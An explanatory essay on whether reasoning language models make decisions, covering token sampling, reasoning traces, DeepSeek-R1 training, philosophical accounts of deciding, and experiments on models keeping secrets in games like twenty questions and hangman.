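# Do reasoning language models make decisions? How intermediate reasoning relates to the final answer

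## How a reasoning model produces an answer

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer, which may be a verdict, a number or an action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek all offer such models. People use them for mathematics and programming, but also for choices, such as whether to approve a claim or which file to delete. It is natural to say that the model decided. Whether that is literally true depends on what happens between the question and the answer, and it is harder to judge because every piece of the text, including the answer, is picked by a random draw.

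For example, a shop might use a reasoning model to handle refund requests. A customer returns a faulty kettle 35 days after buying it, and the shop's policy allows 30 days, with some flexibility for defects. The shop's software sends the model a prompt consisting of the policy, the customer's message and an instruction to end with yes or no.

### From the prompt to the next token

Language models operate on tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. A program cuts the prompt into tokens and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. This vocabulary usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. At each step, the network scores every entry as a candidate for the next position only. It never scores whole sentences or answers against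 each other.

To get those scores, the network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds some information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. In "the kettle leaked when I filled it", for example, the vector for "it" picks up information about the kettle. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the network multiplies the hidden state at the last position by a large matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry. This produces one raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

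A formula called the softmax converts logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. If there are only two candidates, with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 73% and 27%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap between the scaled logits, which changes the probabilities to 88% and 12%. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, which changes them to 62% and 38%. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programmers treat that setting as always choosing the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

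Given the same text, the same network computes the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences that can arise, for instance, from how a server groups requests. A sampler, which is a short procedure outside the network, then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Many samplers first narrow the set of candidate tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and *nucleus* sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) treats both methods, along with temperature, as ways of reshaping the same distribution before the draw.

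The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a given starting state. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the output will be identical if that state, the network, the text, the sampling procedure and the numerical environment are all kept the same. Reproducibility alone does not settle whether such a draw leaves room for a decision.

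The software then appends the chosen token to the text, and the network runs again on the result. In the kettle case, the trace might restate the policy, discuss the defect, and go back and forth for several hundred tokens. The reasoning ends when the sampler draws a special end-of-reasoning token or the run hits a length limit. This token has a logit like any other and is a candidate at every step, so the length of the reasoning depends on the draws unless the limit comes first. After the token, the same network and the same sampler produce the final answer, here a single "yes" or "no".

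### What carries over from one step to the next

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) offers an analogy for this loop. A person is in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets completely, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The person can make progress only because the board keeps what they wrote. According to the paper, the tokens are like the board because they are the only thing that carries information from one step to the next, and the network has to rebuild everything else from them.

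In practice, rebuilding the state mostly means looking up stored results. For every token already processed, the software stores the intermediate results that attention will need at each layer in the key-value cache. Levy and colleagues correctly note that the network could recompute everything in the cache from the text. Two runs with the same text so far therefore have the same cache and the same probabilities for everything that follows. The whiteboard analogy can mislead here because the person in the room loses every calculation that did not reach the board, whereas the network can use its earlier calculations in later steps, whether they are cached or recomputed. Although the text determines the state of the process, that state contains a good deal that a person reading the text would not find in it.

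The sampler discards the random number it uses to pick each token. If it picks "however" when that word had a 5% chance, the text simply contains "however", and every later step builds on it.

A model can also lose access to its earlier reasoning between turns of a conversation, depending on the provider's rules. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its models from before GPT-5.6 by default receive the earlier questions and answers in a new turn but not the earlier reasoning, while the GPT-5.6 models receive the reasoning too. If the shop asks "why did you refuse?" under the older default, the network composes its explanation from a text that contains the refusal but not the trace that led to it.

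Some experimental systems, including the COCONUT and CODI models that *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examines, feed hidden states directly back into the network for a number of steps without converting them into tokens. Those steps produce no written trace and involve no sampling, so little of what follows from sampling applies to them.

### Many possible traces, one probability

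If the shop sends the kettle request a hundred times at a temperature above zero, it gets a hundred different traces, some ending in yes and others in no. The model therefore has a probability of answering yes, and that probability is an average over everything it might have written on the way:

P(answer | question) = Σ over traces P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

The first factor is the probability of one trace, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The second is the probability of the answer given that trace. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this equation. It treats the trace as a hidden variable to sum over, as *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) did.

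Suppose that 60% of the traces dwell on the defect and favour a refund, and that after such a trace the model answers yes 95% of the time. The other 40% dwell on the missed deadline and favour refusal, and after these the model still answers yes 10% of the time. Then

P(yes) = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61

In this example, the outcome probability is 61% at the start, when the text consists of the prompt alone. By the end of the trace it has moved to either 95% or 10%, so the trace nearly fixes the answer before the model draws "yes" or "no". About 73% of the variance in the answer comes from which kind of trace the model happens to write, and the remaining 27% comes from that final draw.

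Zhou and colleagues distinguish the 61% from the probability that the same model assigns to an answer when it writes no trace. The two numbers can differ widely, which is the reason for having a trace.

Setting the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) makes the model pick the most probable next token at each step. These picks need not lead to the most probable answer, so this setting does not reveal a hidden preference either. Suppose that all the deadline traces open with the same token, which has a probability of 40%, while the defect traces open with one of two others at 30% each. Greedy decoding then always takes the 40% token and ends in a refusal, although only 39% of sampled runs end in one.

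Nobody can compute the sum exactly for a real model. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, and reasoning traces commonly run to thousands of tokens. Researchers therefore estimate the probability by running the model many times and counting how often each answer appears. A hundred runs of the kettle case would put the share of yes answers at 61%, give or take about five percentage points.

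### How training produces long traces

Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, often trillions of words, and then train it further for conversation. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe these stages and warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a system only predicts tokens because it learned by predicting them. This inference confuses a system's training objective with a full description of what the system can do. It also overlooks the later training, which has a different aim for reasoning models.

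DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the de facto reference for this kind of training. The simplest version used reinforcement learning to produce a model named R1-Zero. For each question, the model generated 16 outputs at temperature 1. A rule-based check rewarded an output for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the prescribed markers, but did not grade the reasoning. The algorithm then scored each output by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct (leaving the format reward aside), each correct output scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the correct outputs more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable.

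This comparison depends on the sampler. Under greedy decoding, all 16 outputs would be identical and earn the same reward, so the algorithm would have nothing to compare. The variation between runs is therefore also what training used to shape the model's habits of reasoning.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. Longer traces presumably became more common because they more often ended in correct answers, since written steps give the network more computation. DeepSeek's researchers describe the growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation". This is slightly too strong, because they also report that length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, when they raised the maximum output from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. In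 two attempts by other groups to reproduce the results, output length settled at around 5,000 and 9,000 tokens, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). As R1-Zero's outputs grew, phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" appeared in them, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) takes these as signs that the model is reconsidering what it wrote earlier.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training the released model, R1, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. So R1's traces look like orderly human thought partly because the developers wanted readable text. Neither this reward nor the one for correct answers depends on whether the trace accurately describes how the network reached its answer.

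### What outsiders can see

Users of commercial systems rarely see the trace; the "thinking" they read on screen is a summary of it. OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens, though it charges for them, and provides a summary on request. It says the tokens can number from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Google's documentation page *Gemini thinking* also describes the displayed thoughts as summaries of the model's raw thoughts. Anthropic's page *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw text and that a different model writes the summary. Most of Anthropic's recent models return a summary only if the user asks for it.

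The restrictions also limit experiments. Anthropic rejects any request to its current models that changes the temperature or supplies the start of the model's reply. Outside researchers can still repeat a question and count the answers, but they cannot switch to greedy decoding, or cut a trace off halfway and let the model continue from there. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run but which are often much smaller than the commercial ones.

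The mechanics of a run are well understood, but understanding them does not settle where in the run a decision would occur. The kettle case began at 61% and ended near certainty after several hundred draws, of which only the last was between "refund" and "no refund". What would have to be true of such a process for it to count as deciding? If it does decide, does that happen before the first token, somewhere in the trace, or only when the answer appears? And is it the network, the sampler, the text they build up between them, or the system as a whole that decides?

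## What counts as a decision

Whether a run like the kettle case contains a decision depends on what "decision" means. Economists, neuroscientists and philosophers use the word differently, and a system can make decisions in one sense but not in another.

### Four notions of decision

The least demanding notion is selection. Reinforcement learning describes an agent by its policy, written π(a | s), which is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. A decision is then whatever action the policy produces. Decision theory adds a standard for judging the policy. It compares actions by their expected utility,

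EU(a) = Σ_w P(w) × U(a, w)

where w runs over the ways the world might be, and recommends the action with the highest total. Suppose a refund costs the shop £30, and refusing a customer whose kettle really was faulty costs £50 in lost business, while refusing anyone else costs nothing. If the chance of a real fault is 80%, refusing costs £40 on average and the shop should pay. At 50%, refusing costs £25 and the shop should refuse.

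Neither theory requires the system to arrive at its action in a particular way. A language model has a policy at two levels. It has a distribution over next tokens given the text so far, and a distribution over answers given a request. In the kettle case, the distribution over answers is 61% yes and 39% no. In this sense, a language model and a lookup table both make a decision every time they produce an output.

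Neuroscientists usually have in mind a process that takes time. Gold and Shadlen (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Decision Making*, review experiments in which monkeys watch a cloud of flickering dots and report with an eye movement which way the dots drift. While a monkey watches, certain neurons in its parietal cortex fire faster as evidence builds up for one direction, and the eye movement follows shortly after their firing reaches a particular rate. Gold and Shadlen relate this to a statistical procedure that keeps a running total of evidence,

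L = Σᵢ log [P(eᵢ | right) / P(eᵢ | left)]

and stops when L reaches an upper or a lower bound. If each glimpse eᵢ points the correct way 60% of the time, a rightward glimpse adds log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and a leftward one subtracts the same amount. An observer who wants to be right 95% of the time, and who starts with no expectation either way, needs a total of about 2.94 in one direction. That means waiting until one direction leads by eight glimpses.

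The bound matters as much as the total, because reaching it stops evidence collection and starts the movement. A reasoning trace in which the probability of "yes" rises from 61% to 95% resembles the running total, but it would be a decision of this kind only if the rise also caused the reasoning to end.

Many philosophers of action hold that to decide is to settle a question about what to do. Settling it produces an intention, and the standard account of intentions is Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). A human clerk's wish to please a customer is only one consideration among several, but an intention to pay controls what the clerk does next. Unless something new comes up, the clerk stops considering whether to pay and starts working out how. *Agents and Philosophy*, an unsigned online survey, describes Bratman's plans as partial, hierarchical and extended in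 time. It claims, without offering measurements, that current language models tend to revise their plans opportunistically instead of holding to them.

Alfred Mele, in *Motivation and Agency* (2003), treats deciding as the momentary mental act of forming such an intention, by someone who was until then unsettled about what to do. On this view, people have many intentions they never decided on. For example, someone who unlocks the same office door every morning intends to unlock it, but had nothing to settle. Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), separates deciding from judging which option is best, since people can do either without the other. He also studies resolutions, which are intentions people form to resist later temptation. What Bratman, Mele and Holton describe can be called commitment, a state that fixes an option and resists reopening. Commitment to an option requires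 more than the option being likely.

The remaining notion concerns reasons. In *Picking and Choosing*, Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser (1977) discuss a shopper who wants a tin of soup, has no reason to prefer any one of several identical tins, and takes one anyway. They call this picking, and reserve "choosing" for cases where the person's preferences determine which option they take. Donald Davidson's causal theory of action, summarised in *Agents and Philosophy*, adds that the reasons have to cause the action. A clerk may know that a product is defective but refund it only because the customer is a friend, in which case the defect, though a good reason for the refund, is not the clerk's reason for giving it.

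Picking can still produce a commitment. A shopper who has put a tin in the basket does not normally go back to swap it for another.

### Predictions, dispositions and judgements

A forecast that a clerk will pay is right or wrong depending on what the clerk does, whereas the clerk's decision helps cause the payment. This difference is harder to see in language models because the same probability serves both purposes. The network learned to estimate how a text continues, and the sampler then picks each continuation at the estimated rate. A 95% probability of "yes" is only a forecast if a researcher just reads it off, but it helps cause a payment if a shop's software samples from the same distribution and pays out when the answer is "yes".

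The 61% in the kettle case is also a disposition, a fact about how the model would answer over many runs. It holds both before and after the shop sends the request, while a decision is an event within a single run. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but they leave open whether the models have the robust dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. Their questions about representation are mainly about the network, and their questions about action are mainly about the chatbot that developers build by sampling from it. Even a clear answer on dispositions would not show that any particular run contained a decision, just as a person's habit of tipping well does not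 show that they thought about it last night.

Finally, deciding what to do differs from judging that something is true. When a model answers a contest problem in mathematics, the correct answer does not depend on what the model says. When a model calls a tool that deletes a file, it brings about a change. The "yes" in the kettle case both expresses a judgement that the policy covers the defect and triggers a payment. Gold and Shadlen's notion of a decision covers judgements as well as actions, since their monkeys judge which way the dots move, while Mele's covers only actions. Experiments that use mathematics problems therefore bear most directly on how a model reaches a judgement, and they do not by themselves show how it chooses what to do.

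### Five tests

These notions suggest questions that researchers can put to a run of a model:

- Were there live options? Run the same prompt many times and see whether more than one answer has a substantial probability.
- When did the outcome become settled? Fix the text at successive points, generate many fresh continuations from each, and find where the outcome probability comes close to 0 or 1.
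- Does the outcome resist disturbance? Insert an irrelevant or contrary sentence after that point and see whether the answer survives.
- Did the system's own processing fix it? Check whether something else did, such as a hint from the user or a limit on length.
- Would other reasons have changed it? Alter a fact that ought to matter, such as the presence of a defect, and one that ought not to, such as the customer's name.

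Any output counts as a selection, so that sense of "decision" needs none of these tests. Accumulation to a threshold depends mainly on whether there are live options and a moment when the system settles on one. Commitment depends mainly on whether the choice resists disturbance, and choosing for reasons on whether changing the reasons changes the choice. The tests also work on simpler systems, such as the thermostat in the comparison below, which turns the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C.

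| Test | Thermostat | Coin toss | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live options? | Two outputs, which it never compares | Heads and tails, equally likely | The legal moves, which it compares by searching ahead |
| When settled? | When the reading crosses 19°C or 21°C | By the time the coin lands | When the search ends; the leading move can change until then |
| Resists disturbance? | Keeps its current setting between 19°C and 21°C | Only after landing | The move stands, but the engine is free to drop the plan behind it next turn |
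| Own processing? | Yes | No, the throw and the surface fix it | Yes |
| Other reasons? | Only the temperature makes a difference | No | A different position leads to a suitably different move |

The thermostat meets more of the criteria for a decision than one might expect. Its own mechanism determines its output, and the gap between 19°C and 21°C makes it slightly resistant to disturbance. *Agents and Philosophy* cites Daniel Dennett's point that people can usefully describe a thermostat as wanting the room to reach a certain temperature, regardless of what is inside it. This description predicts the heating well, but is a poor reason to say that the thermostat weighed any options.

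The chess engine compares options and responds to a wide range of considerations, yet it need not commit to anything beyond the move it plays. It also shows a weakness in measuring live options by probability. An engine that uses no randomness and searches to a fixed depth always plays the same move in a given position, so the outcome has probability 1 before the search begins. The engine still has to search to find that move, and a different move may rank first partway through. Similarly, a language model that answers "yes" in 99 out of 100 runs may still have compared options. Repeated runs show only how the outcome varies, so they can't detect a comparison that always comes out the same way.

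### A game of twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, consider a game in which a chatbot takes the first player's role. The user asks it to think of an object without naming it, and the chatbot replies that it has one. It then answers each question and, when the user gives up, names an object that fits all its answers, as a person would.

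Many chat interfaces let the user discard the last reply and generate a new one. If the user does this after the reveal, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had not chosen an object at the start. It generated each answer to be consistent with the previous ones, and each answer narrowed the set of possible objects. They use the case to support a wider view of chatbots as playing roles.

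*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web application that uses this game to teach students about language models, and compares the game with a version described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler. In Wheeler's version, the other players secretly agree not to choose a word. Each can answer however they like, as long as some word still fits all the answers so far. The guesser assumes the word was chosen in advance, but the questions helped produce it.

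The argument from the button is strong. Suppose the chatbot has said that its object is an African, plant-eating animal larger than a dog, and that fresh reveals give an elephant 55% of the time, a giraffe 30% and a zebra 15%. All these reveals start from the same text, and therefore from the same hidden states. If something in those states had already determined that the object was an elephant, the giraffe would not appear in 30% of reveals. The chatbot is more likely to reveal an elephant than either other animal, but it has not committed to one.

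Even if all the reveals name an elephant, the chatbot may not have chosen one at the start. It may have computed "elephant" when it claimed to have an object and used it in every answer since. Networks can represent a word before writing it, as some do when they plan a rhyme. But an elephant may also have simply been the most likely animal to fit the answers by the end. To tell which happened, a researcher would have to go back to the start and ask different questions. If the chatbot then says in some runs that its object lives in the sea, it had not already chosen an elephant.

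### Hidden numbers

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned the puzzle into a measurement. Each trial consisted of an instruction to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, a standard reply saying that the model had thought of one, and a question asking whether the number was, say, 4. They put each of the ten possible questions to 17 models, 200 times each, in separate conversations. An honest player with a number in mind says yes to that number and no to the other nine. Whatever the player's favourite numbers are, the chances of a yes must therefore add up to 1:

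Σᵢ P(yes | "is it i?") = Σᵢ P(number = i) = 1

Seven of the 17 models had a total of exactly 0, so they denied every number from 1 to 10. Most of the others were well below 1, including the reasoning models: 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.205 for o3-Mini and 0.005 for QwQ-32B. (The published figure for o1-Mini is −0.005, which must be an error because a sum of probabilities cannot be negative.) Huang and colleagues suggest that the models respond to how likely a guess is to be right, which would favor "no" because any one guess out of ten is probably wrong.

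Three models had totals close to 1. For one of them, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the total of 1.085 was a coincidence. When Huang and colleagues reduced the range to three numbers, the total rose to 2.18, so the model accepted each number about 73% of the time on average. With 20 numbers, the total fell to 0.08.

The design also allows a stricter test than the sum. All the trials share the same text up to the question, so if the model already had a number in mind, it would say yes to that number in every trial and to the others in none. GPT-4o instead accepted 7 in 60.5% of trials, 6 in 20% and 8 in 12.5%. Its answer to "is it 7?" was therefore settled only when the answer was sampled. At a temperature of 0.1, the share for 7 rose to 89.5% and most other numbers dropped to zero, so the model behaved almost exactly like a player with 7 in mind. But lowering the temperature adds no way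 to remember a number and only makes the model follow an existing preference more consistently, in this case a preference for 7 that psychologists have long known in people.

The design gave the reasoning models no chance to write down a number at the moment when a player would choose one. The standard reply states that the model has thought of a number, but no reasoning trace comes before it. Any reasoning therefore happens after the question, when the model has to make sense of a statement that nothing in the text supports. Huang and colleagues take the models' low scores to show that reasoning does not help a model hold a number in mind, but the scores need a different interpretation because of this design.

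In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues asked two versions of GPT-4o to think of an object, then asked up to 250 random comparison questions, such as whether the object was heavier than a cat. They stopped a game when no object in a list of 60 could fit all the answers. Over 200 games, GPT-4o-Mini contradicted itself after 41 questions on average and never finished a game, while GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and finished 13.5% of its games. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stable hidden object. They argue that a model without one has to check each new answer against a growing list of old ones.

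Their control condition weakens this explanation. When they named the object for GPT-4o at every step, it finished only 21% of its games, and the average number of questions before a contradiction fell slightly, to 68. When they also supplied the correct rankings of all the objects by size, weight and so on, it finished 27.5% and contradicted itself in the rest. The missing object may account for some of the failures, but most must have another cause, perhaps the large number of comparisons.

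Their third experiment used a mathematical magic trick. The model had to think of four numbers, follow instructions to copy, shift and discard them, set one aside along the way, and then name the number set aside and the last one remaining. If the model follows the steps correctly, the two are always equal. Without written reasoning, most models matched them in fewer than 6% of 150 trials, although Llama 3.1 405B reached 26%. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in every trial and o3-Mini in 96.7%, but o4-Mini managed only 36%. Some matches were easy to get, since about two thirds of the correct answers from o1-Mini and o4-Mini involved the number 7, and a model that tends to produce one number can pass by giving it twice.

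DeepSeek-R1 got a perfect score, but its replies before the last question were standard phrases, such as "Got it", which contained no numbers. When the last question arrived, the model presumably made up four numbers, applied all the steps to them in its trace, and reported the result. It did work out the answer, but there is no sign that it picked the numbers when the user first asked it to. A consistent final answer is therefore weak evidence of an earlier choice.

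A later paper, *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), reports a similar result from a task with fewer opportunities for arithmetical error. One model secretly selected one of ten candidates, either numbers between 0 and 99 or everyday entities, and a second model questioned it. The first model's target shifted during the game unless the researchers stated it in the context.

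### Writing the object down

In a 2023 footnote, Shanahan and colleagues suggested an easy remedy: the chatbot could write its object in a monologue that the user does not see. Reasoning models now produce such a monologue routinely. If the trace contains the sentence "I'll go with a giraffe", the model can read it at every later step. The probability that the reveal names a giraffe therefore rises close to 1 when the sampler draws the word "giraffe", and the model can check each answer against that choice.

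Whether this works over several turns depends on whether the software keeps the trace. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open-weight reasoning models. In one task, the model hosted a game of hangman, thinking of a word while a player guessed letters. In the other, it played a patient with an undisclosed illness for a medical student to diagnose. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate, either the revealed one or one of four alternatives that fitted the conversation equally well. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed secret and rejected the other four.

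They ran each combination 50 times in several conditions. In the three that matter most here, the software discarded the trace after each turn, kept all the traces, or discarded them but let the model keep a short private note that it rewrote every turn. The models passed the following percentages of games.

| Task and condition | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
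| Hangman, traces discarded | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, traces kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, private note | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, traces discarded | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Diagnosis, traces kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Diagnosis, private note | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

In hangman the effect is very large for all four models. The note was usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full traces, so the models needed only the word, not their whole reasoning. Without the word, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several different candidates, whereas GPT-OSS 20B tended to deny every one, including the one it had named in the other copy.

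The diagnosis results are more mixed, and Qwen3 32B's low scores are partly due to the scoring. The model often named the illness openly during the conversation, which Baldelli and colleagues counted as a failure because the task was to keep it secret. But the model may still have had a specific illness in mind, so the scores depend on whether it kept the secret as well as whether it had settled on an illness.

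Baldelli and colleagues also prove that no system restricted to the public conversation can play properly. Suppose the board shows two blanks followed by ZZ, "jazz" and "fuzz" are both still possible, and the player guesses J. The host must accept the letter if the secret is "jazz" and reject it if the secret is "fuzz". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so a host with access to nothing else has the same probability of accepting J in both. Proper play requires that probability to be 1 for "jazz" and 0 for "fuzz", so choosing at random does not help.

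The proof is sound for a secret that could have been either word, but it does not cover a host that arrives at "jazz" from the opening line of every game. Such a host can stay consistent without memory because it can work out the same word again at each turn, even if the player cannot rule out "fuzz" from the board. The theorem therefore shows only that a host without private memory cannot hold on to a secret that varies between games with the same public text, which is a narrower claim than its wording suggests. GPT-4o's tendency to choose the number 7 at low temperature comes close to the exception of a fixed secret.

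The word in a kept trace largely passes the tests set out earlier. Several words were possible before the model wrote one, the outcome became settled at an identifiable point, and the word survived several turns of guesses and direct questions about rival words. But nothing in the game favours "jazz" over other suitable words, so the model had no reason for its selection and picked the word rather than chose it, like the shopper with the soup. It is also unclear how firm the commitment is. Baldelli and colleagues asked the models to confirm rival words, but did not give them a reason to switch, for example by letting the player come within one letter of winning.

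When the software deletes the trace, the model loses the word it picked. The conversation still contains the model's announcement that it has a word, which was true at the time, but from the next turn on the model is in the same position as one that never picked anything. Baldelli and colleagues report the same failure in the commercial chat interfaces of the time, with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models keep their earlier reasoning, so they can avoid this failure if they write the word down there.

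Deleting the trace matters less in the kettle case, because the refusal stays in the conversation. The shop's request also takes only a single turn, so the whole trace is still available when the model writes "yes" or "no". The fact that a model can't keep a secret between turns therefore doesn't show that it failed to decide within one.

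## Whether drawing from a probability distribution rules out a decision

Even after the model has written its whole trace in the kettle case, a random draw picks the answer. One might conclude from this alone that the model decides nothing. The reasoning, which can be called the sampling argument, goes like this:

1. The network outputs only a probability distribution over possible next tokens.
2. The sampler, using random numbers, fixes which of them occurs.
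3. Nobody decides what chance fixes.
4. So the model does not decide.

The network outputs only a probability distribution, but this doesn't establish how much of the outcome depends on the random draw. Under greedy decoding, none of it does, because the most probable token is always chosen. If random sampling were the only reason to deny that a model decides, the model would decide at temperature 0 and stop deciding at 0.01, even though the network performs the same computation on the same text in both cases.

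Random sampling also has little effect when one token has a probability of 99.9%, since it picks a different token only about once in a thousand draws. But these rare picks add up over a long trace. If the top token has a probability of 99.9% at each of 1,000 draws, the chance that it is picked every time is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so most such traces contain at least one unlikely token.

A distribution over next tokens differs from a distribution over answers, so an unlikely token matters only if it affects the answer. Suppose that after "Since the kettle is faulty," the model gives 10% each to ten tokens, and each begins a different way of granting the refund. The customer gets the money whichever token is drawn. But a single draw near the start of the trace can lead the model to focus on the defect or on the deadline, which moves the probability of a refund from 61% to 95% or 10%.

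### Telling random choices from fixed ones

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, looked for a way to tell from a model's answers whether its choices are random. They told a model that, say, 7 of 10 coin flips had come up heads, and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 flips. If the model answered 70, a program made ten new flips with a 70% chance of heads and gave the model the result. They repeated this for many rounds to form a chain of answers. A model that samples its answers from a stable set of beliefs about coins should end up with the same spread of answers wherever the chain starts. But if a model always multiplies the number of heads by ten, that number varies from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10, and then stays there. The chance of ending at 10 equals the starting share of heads, which is 70% here.

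At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o-mini followed the second pattern, and Cui and Yu conclude that its choices were nearly deterministic despite the sampling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B ended up with the same spread from every starting point, which Cui and Yu classify as random choice. On a second task, predicting how long a man would live given his current age, all six models they tested did the same.

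The test is weaker than these labels suggest. If a model that sees seven heads answered 60, 70 or 80 at random, its chain would still have a 70% chance of ending at 10, as long as its answers matched the observed share on average and it always answered 0 or 100 when the flips were all tails or all heads. The pattern therefore does not show that the individual answers barely vary. Getting the same results from every start does not show that they do vary, because the program in the age task draws each new age at random between 1 and the model's last answer. A model that always answered 78 would produce the same pattern. Cui and Yu mention that a deterministic process could pass as random, but they set the possibility aside. Asking the same question many times and counting the answers would have been more direct.

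A temperature above zero does not make a model's choices random in any interesting sense. Reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer should make answers less random. The effect of a reasoning trace is harder to predict, because the trace can contain a calculation that determines the answer but also adds hundreds of random draws before it. Cui and Yu's results do not measure either effect, because they used models from 2024 and told them to output a single number.

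### Scores plus noise

The Gumbel-max trick, an equivalent way to draw a token, shows what the sampler contributes. The sampler adds an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to each token's score, then takes the token with the highest total. This procedure picks each token with exactly its softmax probability.

The proof is short. A standard Gumbel variable G stays below x with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ). Write sᵢ for the logit of token i divided by the temperature, so that its total is sᵢ + Gᵢ. The probability that token j's total stays below some value y is then

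P(sⱼ + Gⱼ ≤ y) = exp(−exp(sⱼ) × e⁻ʸ)

Token i wins with a total of y if its own total lands at y and all the others stay below it. The density of its own total at y, which is the derivative of the expression above, is exp(sᵢ) × e⁻ʸ × exp(−exp(sᵢ) × e⁻ʸ). Multiplying this by the probabilities for all the other tokens adds up the exponents, and summing over every possible y gives

P(i wins) = ∫ exp(sᵢ) × e⁻ʸ × exp(−S × e⁻ʸ) dy, where S = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

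Substituting u = e⁻ʸ turns this into exp(sᵢ) × ∫ exp(−S × u) du, with u running from 0 to infinity. The integral equals 1/S, so the result is exp(sᵢ) / S, which is the softmax formula.

In this form, a run is a fixed function of the prompt and the noise, so one can change the prompt while keeping the noise the same. Suppose "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 1, and the noise is −0.3 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no". The totals are 1.7 and 1.9, so the model refuses the refund. If a photo of the leak had raised the score for "yes" to 3, the totals would have been 2.7 and 1.9, and the model would have granted the refund. If a different customer name had raised the score for "yes" only to 2.1, its total would have been 1.8, and the model would still have refused.

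Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a sampler that stores the state of the random number generator at every token, so that it can reuse the same noise at the same position after the text is edited. Reusing only the seed is not enough. If a researcher edits the twentieth token and submits the text as a new request, the generator restarts, and the twenty-first token gets the noise that originally went to the first.

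In one example from Chatzi and colleagues, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and ends up alone. They changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and let the model continue with the same noise. The next sentence was identical, but the story then diverged, and Maeve is reunited with a lost love. With fresh noise, it diverged within a few words. Since the noise was the same in the first comparison, only the name can explain the new ending. The method therefore makes the test of whether an irrelevant fact would have changed the outcome more precise. They also had the model invent 114 people, then changed each person's sex while keeping the noise the same. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, even though the median income in the original data was the same for both sexes.

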